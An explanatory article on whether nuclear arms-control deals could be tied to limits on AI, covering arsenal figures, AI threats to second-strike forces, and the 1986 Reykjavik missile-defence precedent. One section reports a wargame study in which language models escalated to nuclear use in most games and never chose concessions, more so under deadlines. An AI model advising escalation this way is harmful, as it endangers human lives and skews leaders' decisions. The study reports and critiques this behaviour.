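# Tying nuclear arms control to limits on artificial intelligence: the "poison pill" question

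## What linkage and "poison pill" mean in arms control

In nuclear arms control, rival states agree to limit their nuclear weapons, or how they handle them, because each expects to be safer under shared restraint than in an open arms race. New START, a 2010 treaty, was the central agreement between the United States and Russia for fifteen years. It expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing replaced it. China has never accepted a limit on the size of its arsenal.

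Governments now discuss artificial intelligence at the same meetings as nuclear weapons. When Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had also agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, but he gave no details. A government could make an agreement on one subject depend on the other. It could refuse to cap its warheads unless its rival limits AI, or accept a cap that ends if the rival's AI passes a specified threshold. No known official text does either.

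### What an arms-control agreement contains

An arms control limit has to apply to something that can be counted. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. The treaty counted every warhead mounted on a deployed long-range missile, but it counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, no matter how many weapons were held for it at its base. The limit did not cover warheads in storage or short-range ("non-strategic" or "tactical") weapons.

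Most agreements also require the parties to share information. Washington and Moscow have long given each other advance notice of missile tests, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. The United States had no such agreement with China in June 2023, when Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, gave a speech proposing wider use of the practice, according to The Seattle Times' *U.S. will try to bring China into arms control talks*. China voluntarily notified the United States and France before it fired a long-range missile from Hainan in September 2024, but it did not notify Japan or the Philippines, which were closer.

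Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments. Much of it relies on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. Inspectors visit bases to check what satellites cannot see, such as how many warheads a missile carries. A withdrawal clause lets a party leave, usually after a notice period and on the ground that its supreme interests are in danger.

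Rivals can also agree on confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or regular exchanges of views, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting forces. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies the AI dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 as confidence-building measures because neither includes verification or enforcement.

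### The arsenals of the three powers

How many weapons a new treaty would have to deal with depends on which ones it counts. Deployed warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Stored warheads lie in central depots and need some preparation before use. Together they make up the military stockpile. Retired warheads have left the stockpile and await dismantlement, and adding them gives the total inventory. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), give these estimates for January 2026:

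| | Deployed | Stored | Military stockpile | Retired | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | about 34 | 586 | 620 | none or negligible | 620 |

The Chinese row is the least certain. In July 2026, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues again estimated in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 warheads, nearly all stored apart from their launchers. The figure of 34 deployed warheads rests partly on private remarks by US officials about submarine patrols. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would require adding roughly 75 to 95 a year. SIPRI estimates that China added about 20 in 2025. Kristensen and colleagues call the projected growth potentially feasible, but they can reproduce even the Pentagon's present count from visible forces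 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos. At 1,000 warheads, China would have only about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

Press reports often mix warhead counts from different years and categories. *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*, a Reuters dispatch in The Straits Times of 19 November 2026, gives about 410 warheads for China, 3,708 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia. The Chinese number dates from 2023, the American one is a stockpile, and the Russian one includes retired warheads. Comparing these figures directly makes Russia appear to have some 1,700 more warheads than the United States. The gap is 700 for stockpiles and under 400 for total inventories.

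The deployed column can also mislead, because it lists both large powers with well over 1,550 warheads, the old treaty limit. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a web page they have since updated with 2026 figures, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) count weapons kept at bomber bases as deployed, which makes their totals higher than the treaty's own data. The American figure also includes about 100 tactical bombs in Europe.

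No treaty now limits how many nuclear weapons the United States, Russia or China may build or deploy. The table also suggests why a new one is hard to write. A common ceiling at the New START level would be at least twice China's entire stockpile, so it would restrain only the other two. Equal percentage cuts would preserve China's numerical inferiority. Because the three countries have few equivalent warhead concessions to trade, negotiators have a reason to look for something else to include in a deal.

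### Linkage

Linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement or conduct on another. It need not be hostile. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rests on a linkage in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and the nuclear powers promise to move towards disarmament. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, calls this the grand bargain at the heart of the treaty. The bargain brought most of the world's states into one agreement, but it is under strain. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an outcome document.

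Linkage can also stop talks from starting. Lindsay Rand, a nuclear policy scholar at Stanford, gives the war in Ukraine as an example: Russia has repeatedly refused arms-control negotiations with the United States on the ground that it cannot treat issues of strategic stability separately. In *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, Rand (2024) expected that some states would refuse to discuss AI in nuclear command until they received concessions that their rivals were reluctant to make, such as cuts in certain missiles, and that neither subject would progress. Other participants at a 2024 preparatory meeting for the Non-Proliferation Treaty hoped that a shared interest in AI safety would revive stalled diplomacy.

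In Rand's scenario, a state makes a nuclear concession to secure AI restraint. The label "poison pill" is tempting for the reverse arrangement, in which a state must accept AI restraint to secure a nuclear limit. Her warning is also strongest for large forums that are already deadlocked, where each new topic gives an unwilling state another reason to stall. It is weaker when two governments both want a limit and are negotiating its terms.

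### Two senses of "poison pill"

In a legislature, a poison pill is a provision added to a bill to keep members who would otherwise support it from voting for it. The counterpart in diplomacy is a wrecking condition, a demand added to a negotiation that the other side is expected to refuse, whether or not that is its purpose. The definition doesn't depend on purpose because outsiders can rarely establish it. Russia, for instance, argues that any new nuclear agreement should also cover France and Britain. It may want their weapons counted or a respectable way to refuse an agreement, and the demand would look the same either way.

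In a hypothetical example that is purely nuclear, Washington would discuss warhead limits only after Beijing published the location of every warhead it owns. In a hypothetical AI example, Beijing would discuss warhead limits only after American companies stopped training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time.

The term has a different meaning in corporate law, where a poison pill is a shareholder rights plan that takes effect only if a hostile bidder buys more than a stated fraction of a company, often between 10 and 20 per cent. All the other shareholders may then buy new shares at a steep discount, which reduces the bidder's percentage stake and makes the takeover far more expensive. A board adopts such a plan hoping that the threshold will lead the bidder to negotiate and that the plan will never be used. The treaty counterpart is a termination trigger, a clause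 that suspends or ends an agreement's obligations if a stated event occurs. For example, a cap on deployed warheads would lapse if either side fielded more than an agreed number of missile interceptors. An AI version would end the cap if either side gave an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons without a human decision.

A termination trigger names in advance the event that leads to exit, whereas an ordinary withdrawal clause lets the departing state judge whether its supreme interests are in danger. Naming the event makes exit more predictable, provided both sides can tell whether it has happened.

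The corporate comparison is limited, because shares are easy to count and a court can enforce a rights plan, while nuclear-armed states have no court above them. A rights plan also hurts only the bidder, whereas both sides lose a warhead limit when it lapses. The threat therefore deters only a state that values the limit more than what it would gain by violating the condition. A trigger can also be so sensitive that the other side refuses to sign, which makes it a wrecking condition as well. "Poison pill," when applied to an AI condition in nuclear talks, is an analogy taken from these two settings rather than an established term among negotiators.

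### Four things that AI restraint could mean

**The human-control pledge** is a political commitment that people, not AI, decide on the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence took more than a year to negotiate, according to *Η απειλή των πυρηνικών όπλων στα χρόνια της ΑΙ* (2025), an opinion article in the Greek daily Ta Nea. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, considers the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold each other to it. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball proposes a binding version. He also wants talks on automated "firebreaks", technical blocks inside command systems against AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. The pledge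 probably forbids something nobody does yet, since Kristensen and Korda report the common assumption that AI is now used mainly for support tasks such as maintenance and training simulators.

**No AI attacks on nuclear command.** This limit would protect the other side's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and procedures through which a state decides on and orders nuclear use. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises two versions, which participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts put forward in September 2026. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants an explicit ban on AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would give only humans the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on them, which would still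 permit an attack that a person had authorised.

**Limits on AI-enabled weapons** would cover drones, missiles and other arms that find or strike targets with little human involvement. Talks on such weapons have gone on in Geneva for years. The Israeli news site ynet, in *ברית מפתיעה* ("a surprising alliance"), relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian lawyers struck several requirements from the draft there, including human approval of targets picked by an algorithm. Such weapons affect the nuclear balance when they threaten nuclear forces. Kimball warns that an AI-targeted strike on nuclear infrastructure could provoke nuclear retaliation, and he says India launched such an attack against Pakistan in 2025. SIPRI says more cautiously that, in the same conflict, India hit air and missile bases that are likely to have nuclear-related roles.

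**Limits on frontier AI itself.** A state would accept a ceiling on the general-purpose AI systems that its companies or laboratories build, perhaps through a cap on compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run them. Nothing that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 goes this far. Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that AI safety rules are hard for the two countries even to set up, because trust is very low and neither wants to restrict itself if the other may not. Verification is also difficult because, as Ta Nea observes, counting algorithms is different from counting missiles and warheads.

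### Where an AI condition can sit

A government can impose an AI condition at three stages, and the four kinds of restraint do not suit each stage equally well. It can make restraint a precondition that the other side must meet before talks begin. It can negotiate a package deal in which both sides accept AI and nuclear commitments together. Or it can write a termination trigger into a nuclear agreement, which would operate only after the agreement takes effect.

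The human-control pledge is the easiest precondition, because the United States and China have already endorsed it. Russia might balk, having opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies. But the pledge has little to do with warhead numbers, since a state that promises to keep people in charge of launch decisions needs as many warheads as before. It would also make a poor trigger, because evidence of a breach would be in command software that states guard closely.

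A ban on AI attacks against nuclear command bears more directly on the size of arsenals. A state that fears losing its command links early in a war has reason to want more warheads, or more of them on alert, so pairing the ban with a cap makes some sense. But it would be dangerous to let a breach of the ban end the nuclear limits. The experts in the US-China dialogue warn that after such an incident a government might have minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked, and that a malfunction could look like an ordered attack. Ending the limits at that moment would remove a restraint just when both sides needed it.

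AI-enabled weapons can have the closest tie to warhead numbers, at least when they threaten a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, two former US officials interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, discuss future AI that could make the oceans transparent and expose missile submarines. A state can accept a small arsenal if enough of it would survive an attack, so it could reasonably ask for limits on submarine-hunting systems in return for a cap on warheads. That exchange fits most naturally in a package deal. A trigger is also possible if the parties can define a system they can count, which is difficult when the autonomy is software inside an ordinary drone. Making a general limit on AI-enabled weapons a precondition would probably wreck the talks, given what the United States and Russia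 did to the Geneva draft.

Frontier AI has the least settled connection to warhead numbers, because a general-purpose system affects the nuclear balance only through how its owner later uses it. Trump said of the AI race after Shenzhen, "Whoever wins, that side wins", and a president who believes that will not stop the race to get nuclear talks started. Making such a halt a precondition would therefore very likely wreck the talks. A package would need an agreed rate of exchange between warheads and computing power, which nobody has. A trigger would require less at the outset, since both sides could keep developing AI up to a stated threshold, but each would need to be able to see the other approaching it.

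## How AI could change the nuclear balance

A government that agrees to cut its warheads has to believe that enough of the remaining ones would survive an attack. New START lasted fifteen years, and over such a period a rival can get much better at finding and destroying weapons. A government that expects AI to speed this up has a reason to keep more warheads than it needs today, or to ask for limits on the rival's AI before cutting its own warheads.

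The concern is that AI could weaken a state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to take that capability away. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal in one strike, cut the links through which leaders order retaliation, or shoot down the missiles that survive. These methods reinforce each other. An attacker with good missile defence does not have to destroy every launcher, and one that delays the other side's orders has more time to find them.

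### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks, which they hide away from their bases. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. Machine learning is good at picking known shapes out of large sets of images, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so training images are easy to get. Even an approximate position would help an attacker. In most unclassified models of an attack on these launchers, according to Winter-Levy, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the area where a launcher might be. If AI shrinks that area, the same number of warheads covers more launchers.

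The sensors still have to cover the right place often enough. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) examined a claim that satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, together with drones and other aircraft, could track launchers in real time. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 24 kilometres between passes. The paper identified scale as the main hurdle, because an attacker has to follow all of a country's launchers and process the data quickly enough to aim a strike. Defenders also have cheap countermeasures, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoy vehicles or driving faster, and in a war they could attack the satellites.

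The 2026 war between the United States and Iran is the closest thing to a recent test. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), American and Israeli forces used AI to sort through hundreds of thousands of moving objects, and American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. For months afterward, Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before loitering American drones found them. AI-assisted hunting was evidently fast and worked on a large scale, but a disarming nuclear strike requires finding everything at once, and the hunt for Iranian weapons did not achieve that. American drones could also loiter over Iran, which they would be unlikely to manage over Russia or China.

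### A worked example with 100 launchers

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has the same probability of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is that probability raised to the 100th power. The table compares this force with one of 20 launchers.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Expected survivors of 20 | Chance that none of 20 survives |
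|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | effectively zero | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% | 2 | 12% |
| 0.98 | 2 | 13% | 0.4 | 67% |

An attacker with a 0.9 chance of destroying each launcher has almost no chance of disarming the larger force. The smaller force is already at risk at that rate, and an improvement to 0.98 makes its complete destruction more likely than not. Cuts therefore make a force more sensitive to better detection. A state that wants ten launchers to survive on average needs 20 of them when the attacker's success rate is 0.5, 100 at 0.9 and 500 at 0.98. If it expects its rival's success rate to rise in this way during the life of a treaty, it will hesitate to give up launchers or warheads now.

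Misses are probably not independent, because they tend to share a cause. One kind of netting, for example, might defeat the same algorithm everywhere. Suppose that nine times out of ten the tracking system works and the attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.99, but that one time in ten the defender has fooled it and the probability falls to 0.09. The average probability of destroying a launcher is still 0.9, and the expected number of survivors is still 10. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.003 per cent to 33 per cent, and one time in ten about 91 launchers survive. Correlated errors therefore make both complete success and disastrous failure more likely, and the attacker may not know beforehand which to expect.

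Decoys help the defender more reliably. If a defender with 100 launchers adds 100 decoys that the attacker cannot tell from real ones, and the attacker can strike only 100 targets, about half the strikes hit decoys. Even if each strike has a 0.9 chance of destroying its target, about 55 launchers survive, compared with 10 without decoys. The benefit disappears if AI learns to tell decoys from launchers, so the defender has to keep improving the decoys.

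Even a 13 per cent chance of disarming a rival is a poor basis for starting a nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much an attacker would have to gain for a first strike to be worthwhile. Without a fixed-cost term, the threshold is D(1 − π)/π, where π is the probability of disarming the rival and D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. At 13 per cent, the gain would have to be about six and a half times that damage, and at 33 per cent about twice. The formula assumes that one surviving missile would do as much damage as ninety, and it compares attacking with a peaceful status quo. In a crisis, a leader who expects the other side to strike anyway may instead compare attacking with being struck first, and could then accept much worse odds.

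### Detecting submarines

Missile submarines are harder to find than trucks because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Navies mainly listen for sound instead, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide without having detected each other. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, including sonar, instruments that register the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and satellite radar used to search for wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine the sensors found.

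Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a country with a large AI lead could make this work across whole oceans. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes a large constellation of radar satellites, which work through cloud and darkness and could also be used to look for mobile launchers. A second constellation would carry lasers, which he says can detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

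Pimpale's proposal has gaps. Radar can detect the wake only under certain conditions, the lasers need clear weather, and both give positions that soon go out of date. Continuous tracking would depend on the drones, but Winter-Levy says that most have little endurance and that they can communicate covertly only over short distances. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and a defender can play recorded submarine noise through underwater loudspeakers to mislead the search. Because one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, the attack can fail if a single submarine escapes. Pimpale cites research on wakes but no trial in which anyone tracked a whole submarine fleet. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, which concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

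History gives some reason for caution about that forecast. During parts of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. A state with noisy submarines or unfavorable geography could lose the ability to hide them long before the oceans as a whole became transparent.

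### Guiding missile defence

A defence against long-range missiles has less than 30 minutes to detect the launch, track objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them. American defences would probably stop a single missile, but their success rate would fall sharply against a large salvo. AI can improve predictions of a missile's path and help separate warheads from decoys. But an algorithm needs reliable data on the enemy's decoys to learn the difference, and the enemy can hide them or stage misleading missile tests.

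Cost has always been the larger obstacle to missile defence. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, which would put the defender at a losing disadvantage. If AI automated most design and engineering, he argues, an interceptor might cost $100,000 and the advantage would reverse. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics.

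Pimpale's evidence supports a smaller saving. At the two launch companies whose accounts he examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, production makes up 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and research and administration make up the rest. If AI made research and administration free and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper production. He expects some savings there, since production includes office work and expensive components, but it also includes welding, assembly and materials.

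Current plans are far from reversing the attacker's cost advantage over missile defence. Winter-Levy put the cost of a system that might stop North Korea's missiles at about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Even a perfect missile shield, which the United States does not promise from its Golden Dome programme, would not stop bombs delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defence.

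Missile defence can stop most of the retaliation from a state that has lost most of its launchers. If ten of the 100 launchers in the example survive, each with one warhead, a defence that stops four missiles in five lets only two through. The same defence would be nearly useless against a full salvo that exhausted its interceptors.

### Cyberattack on nuclear command

A cyberattack on a state's nuclear command, control and communications system could blind early-warning systems or stop orders from reaching the forces. AI speeds up the search for software flaws, as Anthropic's Mythos model has demonstrated. Pimpale, however, expects attackers to confuse or delay a warning system, or reduce its operators' confidence in it, and thinks they are unlikely to hack it outright.

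Redundancy is the main protection. The American network has more than 150 separate systems by Lalwani's count, and some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Operators can disconnect important systems from outside networks and use printed codes. An attacker also cannot rehearse on the real network, because the other side might mistake the test for the start of a war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter that may instruct them to fire if an attack has destroyed the country, and Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to order retaliation if the leadership is dead.

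Outside evidence is weaker for cyberattack than for the other mechanisms. AI's ability to find flaws in commercial software shows that it can hack well, but not that it can break into a classified network that is partly analogue. Because a disabled network can recover, the most likely military use of a cyberattack is to gain time for other attacks. Even so, a government that cannot rule out such an attack may give more officers the authority to launch nuclear weapons, which makes an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely.

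### Shortening decision time

Leaders traditionally have about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and respond. AI Frontiers puts the figure at under 10 minutes for boost-glide weapons. These weapons use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders see them later even though they do not fly much faster than ordinary long-range missiles.

Much of this effect comes from the flight path and does not depend on AI. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) analyses weapons that enter a low orbit and drop out of it near the target. Ground radar confirms an ordinary missile attack about 20 minutes before impact, but it would give less than ten minutes' warning of an orbital weapon, and the defender might learn the target only two minutes before impact. But in the cases the study considers, the United States would still have time to launch a response, so an attacker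 could not be confident of escaping retaliation.

AI might also give leaders back some of their time to decide. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) sets out the argument that AI could make early warning more accurate and reduce the risk of missing a real attack. As a reason for doubt, the paper describes VRYAN, a computer program the Soviet Union used in the 1980s to estimate the risk of an American first strike. It links the program to the scare of 1983, when Moscow raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. An adversary could also feed false data to a modern warning system, and officers with five minutes to decide have little chance of noticing.

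### Language models in simulated crises

Advisers under time pressure may turn to AI for advice as well as for warning. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models reason about nuclear escalation. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

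On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

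At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. This figure is a share of games rather than decisions, which AI Frontiers obscures when it describes the models as reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule raised a lesser action by GPT-5.2 to that level. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

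GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline, and in all eight appearances in games with one. If this pattern holds more widely, an AI adviser that seems restrained in ordinary testing could recommend escalation when time is short.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding and that newer models may behave differently. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of time pressure and scenario. The scoring also rewarded escalation, because the side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The win rates are therefore a poor guide to real crises. No humans played the same games, although Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive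 than national security experts.

Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and the United States and China have pledged to keep people in charge of those decisions. The results bear on the narrower risk that leaders will rely on analysis from software whose behaviour changes with how a problem is framed. They don't show whether AI can find a submarine or disarm a rival.

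### Would advanced AI end deterrence?

The boldest claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a still more capable "superintelligence" could locate an adversary's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider this possible but far from obvious. The weapons are old technology and are not networked. Commentators can also too easily imagine an AI that could solve any problem without difficulty.

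Pimpale argues that a disarming strike was always physically possible, but that its cost deterred countries from attempting one. A country with a large AI lead could build the necessary satellites, underwater drones and interceptors all at once, while its rival still paid as much as before for each new silo. He adds that very accurate, low-yield weapons could reduce the deaths from such a strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral barrier to it.

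The political scientist James Fearon gives the fullest reply in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. A disarming strike works only if thousands of uncertain steps all succeed, and nobody can test the whole sequence. An AI might calculate a high probability of success, but its owner could not check the number. The defender can add decoys, isolate its command systems, move submarines into large inland lakes or hide weapons near the attacker's cities. Many of these measures need no advanced AI. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point points out that AI can also improve deception, for example with underwater drones that could imitate the sound of a missile submarine.

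Fearon's argument is more convincing about a sudden attack than about a long build-up. Most leaders would be reluctant to attack using an untested plan, and satellites and interceptors take years to build, so a rival would have warning. But if AI let one country design and produce them much faster than others could respond, the defender's options would help less. Lalwani concedes that very rapid AI progress could change her own conclusion. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how quickly an AI lead turns into deployed hardware, and no evidence from 2025 or 2026 settles that. The Cold War record gives Fearon some support, since the periods when American forces could track many Soviet submarines did not lead to an attack.

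States may react before anyone has the capability. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe a rival's AI can do. A government that fears for its deterrent may build more weapons, plan to launch on warning or, as Goldstein and Salib suggest, install systems that fire automatically. Fearon accepts that measures to restore deterrence can be dangerous as well as costly. China has particular reason to worry because its arsenal is small and mostly undeployed.

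A threatened state's choice of measures matters a great deal for arms control. More decoys and better-protected command links don't require more warheads, so a state could adopt them under a warhead cap. But decoys and concealment make it harder for the other side to count launchers, and a treaty that bans them to make verification easier also makes the state's force easier to destroy.

A treaty could instead limit the systems that threaten nuclear weapons. Pimpale mentions caps on satellite constellations, interceptors and the computing power that states devote to military research, but he doubts that the leading country would agree, because only the lagging one would gain. He overlooks that the lagging country could, in return, promise not to build a larger arsenal. That promise would have some value to the leader because, as Pimpale himself says, a larger arsenal would protect the lagging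 country in the short term. The promise loses value as the leader becomes able to destroy new missiles more cheaply than its rival can build them, so the lagging country has a reason to bargain early.

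## Missile defence as the condition: Reykjavik, START I and START II, 1986 to 2002

The Soviet Union attempted this kind of early bargain in 1986, when it offered deep cuts to its nuclear arsenal if the United States held back missile defence technology that did not yet work. Ronald Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983 to research whether layered defences, some of them in space, could shoot down ballistic missiles. Until 2002, Moscow kept tying nuclear reductions to American restraint in missile defence. This is the closest precedent for a nuclear agreement that depends on restraint in AI.

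The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 already limited each superpower to a small ground-based defence. It had no end date, though either side could leave on six months' notice. Such a limit matters more as arsenals shrink. If a defence can stop 500 warheads, a side that fires 6,000 gets 5,500 through, but a side that has cut its force to 600 gets at most 100 through, and fewer if it has already lost some to a first strike. Nazarkin (2021), who led the Soviet delegation at the end of the strategic arms talks, describes Moscow's fear that a shield would encourage the United States to strike first.

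### The offers at Reykjavik

Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. In their briefing papers, US officials hoped at best for a ceiling on missile warheads between the US proposal of 5,500 and the Soviet one of 6,400, according to *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), a collection of declassified records from both governments. Gorbachev proposed far more on the first morning. He offered to halve all strategic arms, eliminate the longer-range intermediate missiles in Europe, limit the Soviet ones in Asia, and open talks on shorter-range missiles, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit. In return, both sides would adhere to the ABM Treaty for ten years and keep work on space-based defences inside laboratories. Nazarkin recalls that Moscow had originally wanted a pledge of 15 to 20 years.

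By the last session, on the afternoon of 12 October, each side had a written text. The American notes of that session, in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* archive, contain both texts.

| | Soviet text | Final American text |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years | No withdrawal for ten years |
| Work on missile defence | No testing of space components in space, except research and testing in laboratories | Research, development and testing that the ABM Treaty permits |
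| First five years | Halve strategic arms | Halve strategic arms |
| Second five years | Eliminate the remaining strategic arms, including bombers | Eliminate all remaining ballistic missiles |
| After ten years | Negotiate a solution acceptable to both sides | Either side may deploy defences unless both agree otherwise |

An earlier American draft, which Reagan read out the same afternoon, contained the opposite linkage. The United States would observe the limits on defensive work during the second five years only as long as both sides kept destroying missiles at the appropriate pace.

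The two leaders quickly settled their disagreement over which weapons to eliminate. Reagan said he would be happy to get rid of all nuclear weapons, Gorbachev said they could do that, and the US secretary of state, George Shultz, said, "Let's do it." They agreed that their delegations in Geneva could draft the treaty. The agreement now depended on what the United States would be allowed to do with SDI in the meantime.

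### Why neither leader would give way

Gorbachev would sign only if the text included the word "laboratory", which Reagan refused to accept. Reagan argued that a shield could not threaten anyone after ten years, because both sides would have destroyed their missiles by then. He wanted it in case some future "madman" built new ones, and compared it to keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons. He also promised to share the technology.

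Gorbachev worried more about the ten years themselves. The Soviet Union would destroy its missiles while the United States tested a defence in space, and the defence might be ready just as the last Soviet missiles disappeared. This was a serious objection, but Reagan's worry was reasonable too. In a nearly disarmed world, a government that had hidden a few missiles could threaten everyone else, and a ban on defences would make that easier. Both men wanted protection against the other side's bad faith, but the protection each wanted would increase the other's risk. In the experts' overnight talks, Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, had already told the Americans that their proposal required "an exceptional level of trust" and that Moscow could not accept it.

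Both leaders also expected trouble at home. Reagan had promised the public not to give up SDI, and said that conceding the point would hurt him badly. Gorbachev predicted that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he agreed to deep cuts while letting the Americans test weapons in space. He also warned that an agreement with a winner and a loser would not last, because the loser would work to undermine it after ratification.

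Reagan finally asked for the concession as a personal favour. Gorbachev answered that he could have understood a request to buy grain from American farmers, but this was a matter of principle. The meeting broke up a few minutes later. In the Soviet version, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, Reagan said as they parted that he thought Gorbachev had not wanted an agreement anyway, while the American notes end with greetings to Nancy Reagan.

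### What "laboratory" meant

The summit ended over the word "laboratory", which had no agreed meaning. Paul Nitze, a senior American negotiator, later pointed out that neither "research" nor "laboratory" appears in the ABM Treaty, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*. Article V of the treaty prohibits developing, testing or deploying space-based defences. Under the "broad" interpretation, however, an agreed statement attached to the treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on new technologies, such as lasers, up to deployment. Under the "restrictive" interpretation, neither side could test prototypes in space. Soviet writers claimed that Washington had held the restrictive view until it decided to proceed with SDI in 1983. The final American text would have permitted whatever the ABM Treaty permitted,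 so each side could have kept applying its own interpretation.

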